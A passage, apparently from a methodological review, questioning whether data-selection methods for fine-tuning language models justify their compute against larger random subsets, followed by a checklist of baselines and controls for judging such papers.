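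But random selection takes even less compute, and papers usually don't compare their method with training on a larger random subset for the same total time. Training on a random tenth of Skywork would take only about 13 minutes, while Qi and colleagues' whole procedure took 83, long enough to train on a random two-thirds of the dataset. In the time BeeS takes, someone could train on a random third of UltraFeedback. Neither paper includes such a run, so we don't know whether their selected tenth would still beat these larger random subsets.

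*When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (2026) makes the same distinction with a hypothetical example. Two plans each use 100 units of compute for training, and the plan with selected data scores higher, but selecting the data took another 20 units. This shows that the selected data are better for the same amount of training, but not which plan would score higher if the 100 units had to cover selection too, leaving 80 for training. Both comparisons are useful, and a paper should state which one it makes.

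Fine-tuning studies give some reason to doubt that selection is worth the compute. *Chasing Random* found that selection often took more compute than fine-tuning on the full dataset, without a matching improvement. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, a method that compares embeddings outperformed LESS and used less compute. LESS couldn't be run on the pool of 5.8 million examples because it would have required computing gradients for every example three times.

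The compute per use also depends on how often the scores are useful. *Let the Target Select for Itself* reports the total GPU hours for selecting data from four pools for three tasks, where its method needed 69% less selection compute than LESS. The reduction could be different with one pool and one task, so papers should report the compute for preparation, scoring and training separately.

### A checklist for judging a paper

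| What to look for | What remains open without it |
|---|---|
| Random subsets of the same size, from several draws | Whether the scores did better than a lottery |
| The starting model's own score | Whether training improved the model or only harmed it less |
| The same number of updates for the selected, random and full data | Whether the gain came from shorter training |
| Rivals at their authors' ratio and at a common one, with a published score reproduced | Whether the rivals had a fair chance |
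| Equal tuning of the learning rate and $\beta$ for every arm | Whether extra trials or an unsuitable recipe decided the result |
| Separate prompts for tuning and testing, and a judge unrelated to the scorer | Whether the method learned the test or the judge's tastes |
| A paired interval for the lead, based on several seeds | Whether another run would reverse the result |
| A length-matched random subset | Whether the method mainly selected for length |
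| General benchmarks, reported separately by skill | Whether better chat came at the expense of other abilities |
| At least two judges and two target models | Whether the result holds outside one setup |
| Total compute, with a random arm that gets the same total | Whether selection was worth its cost |
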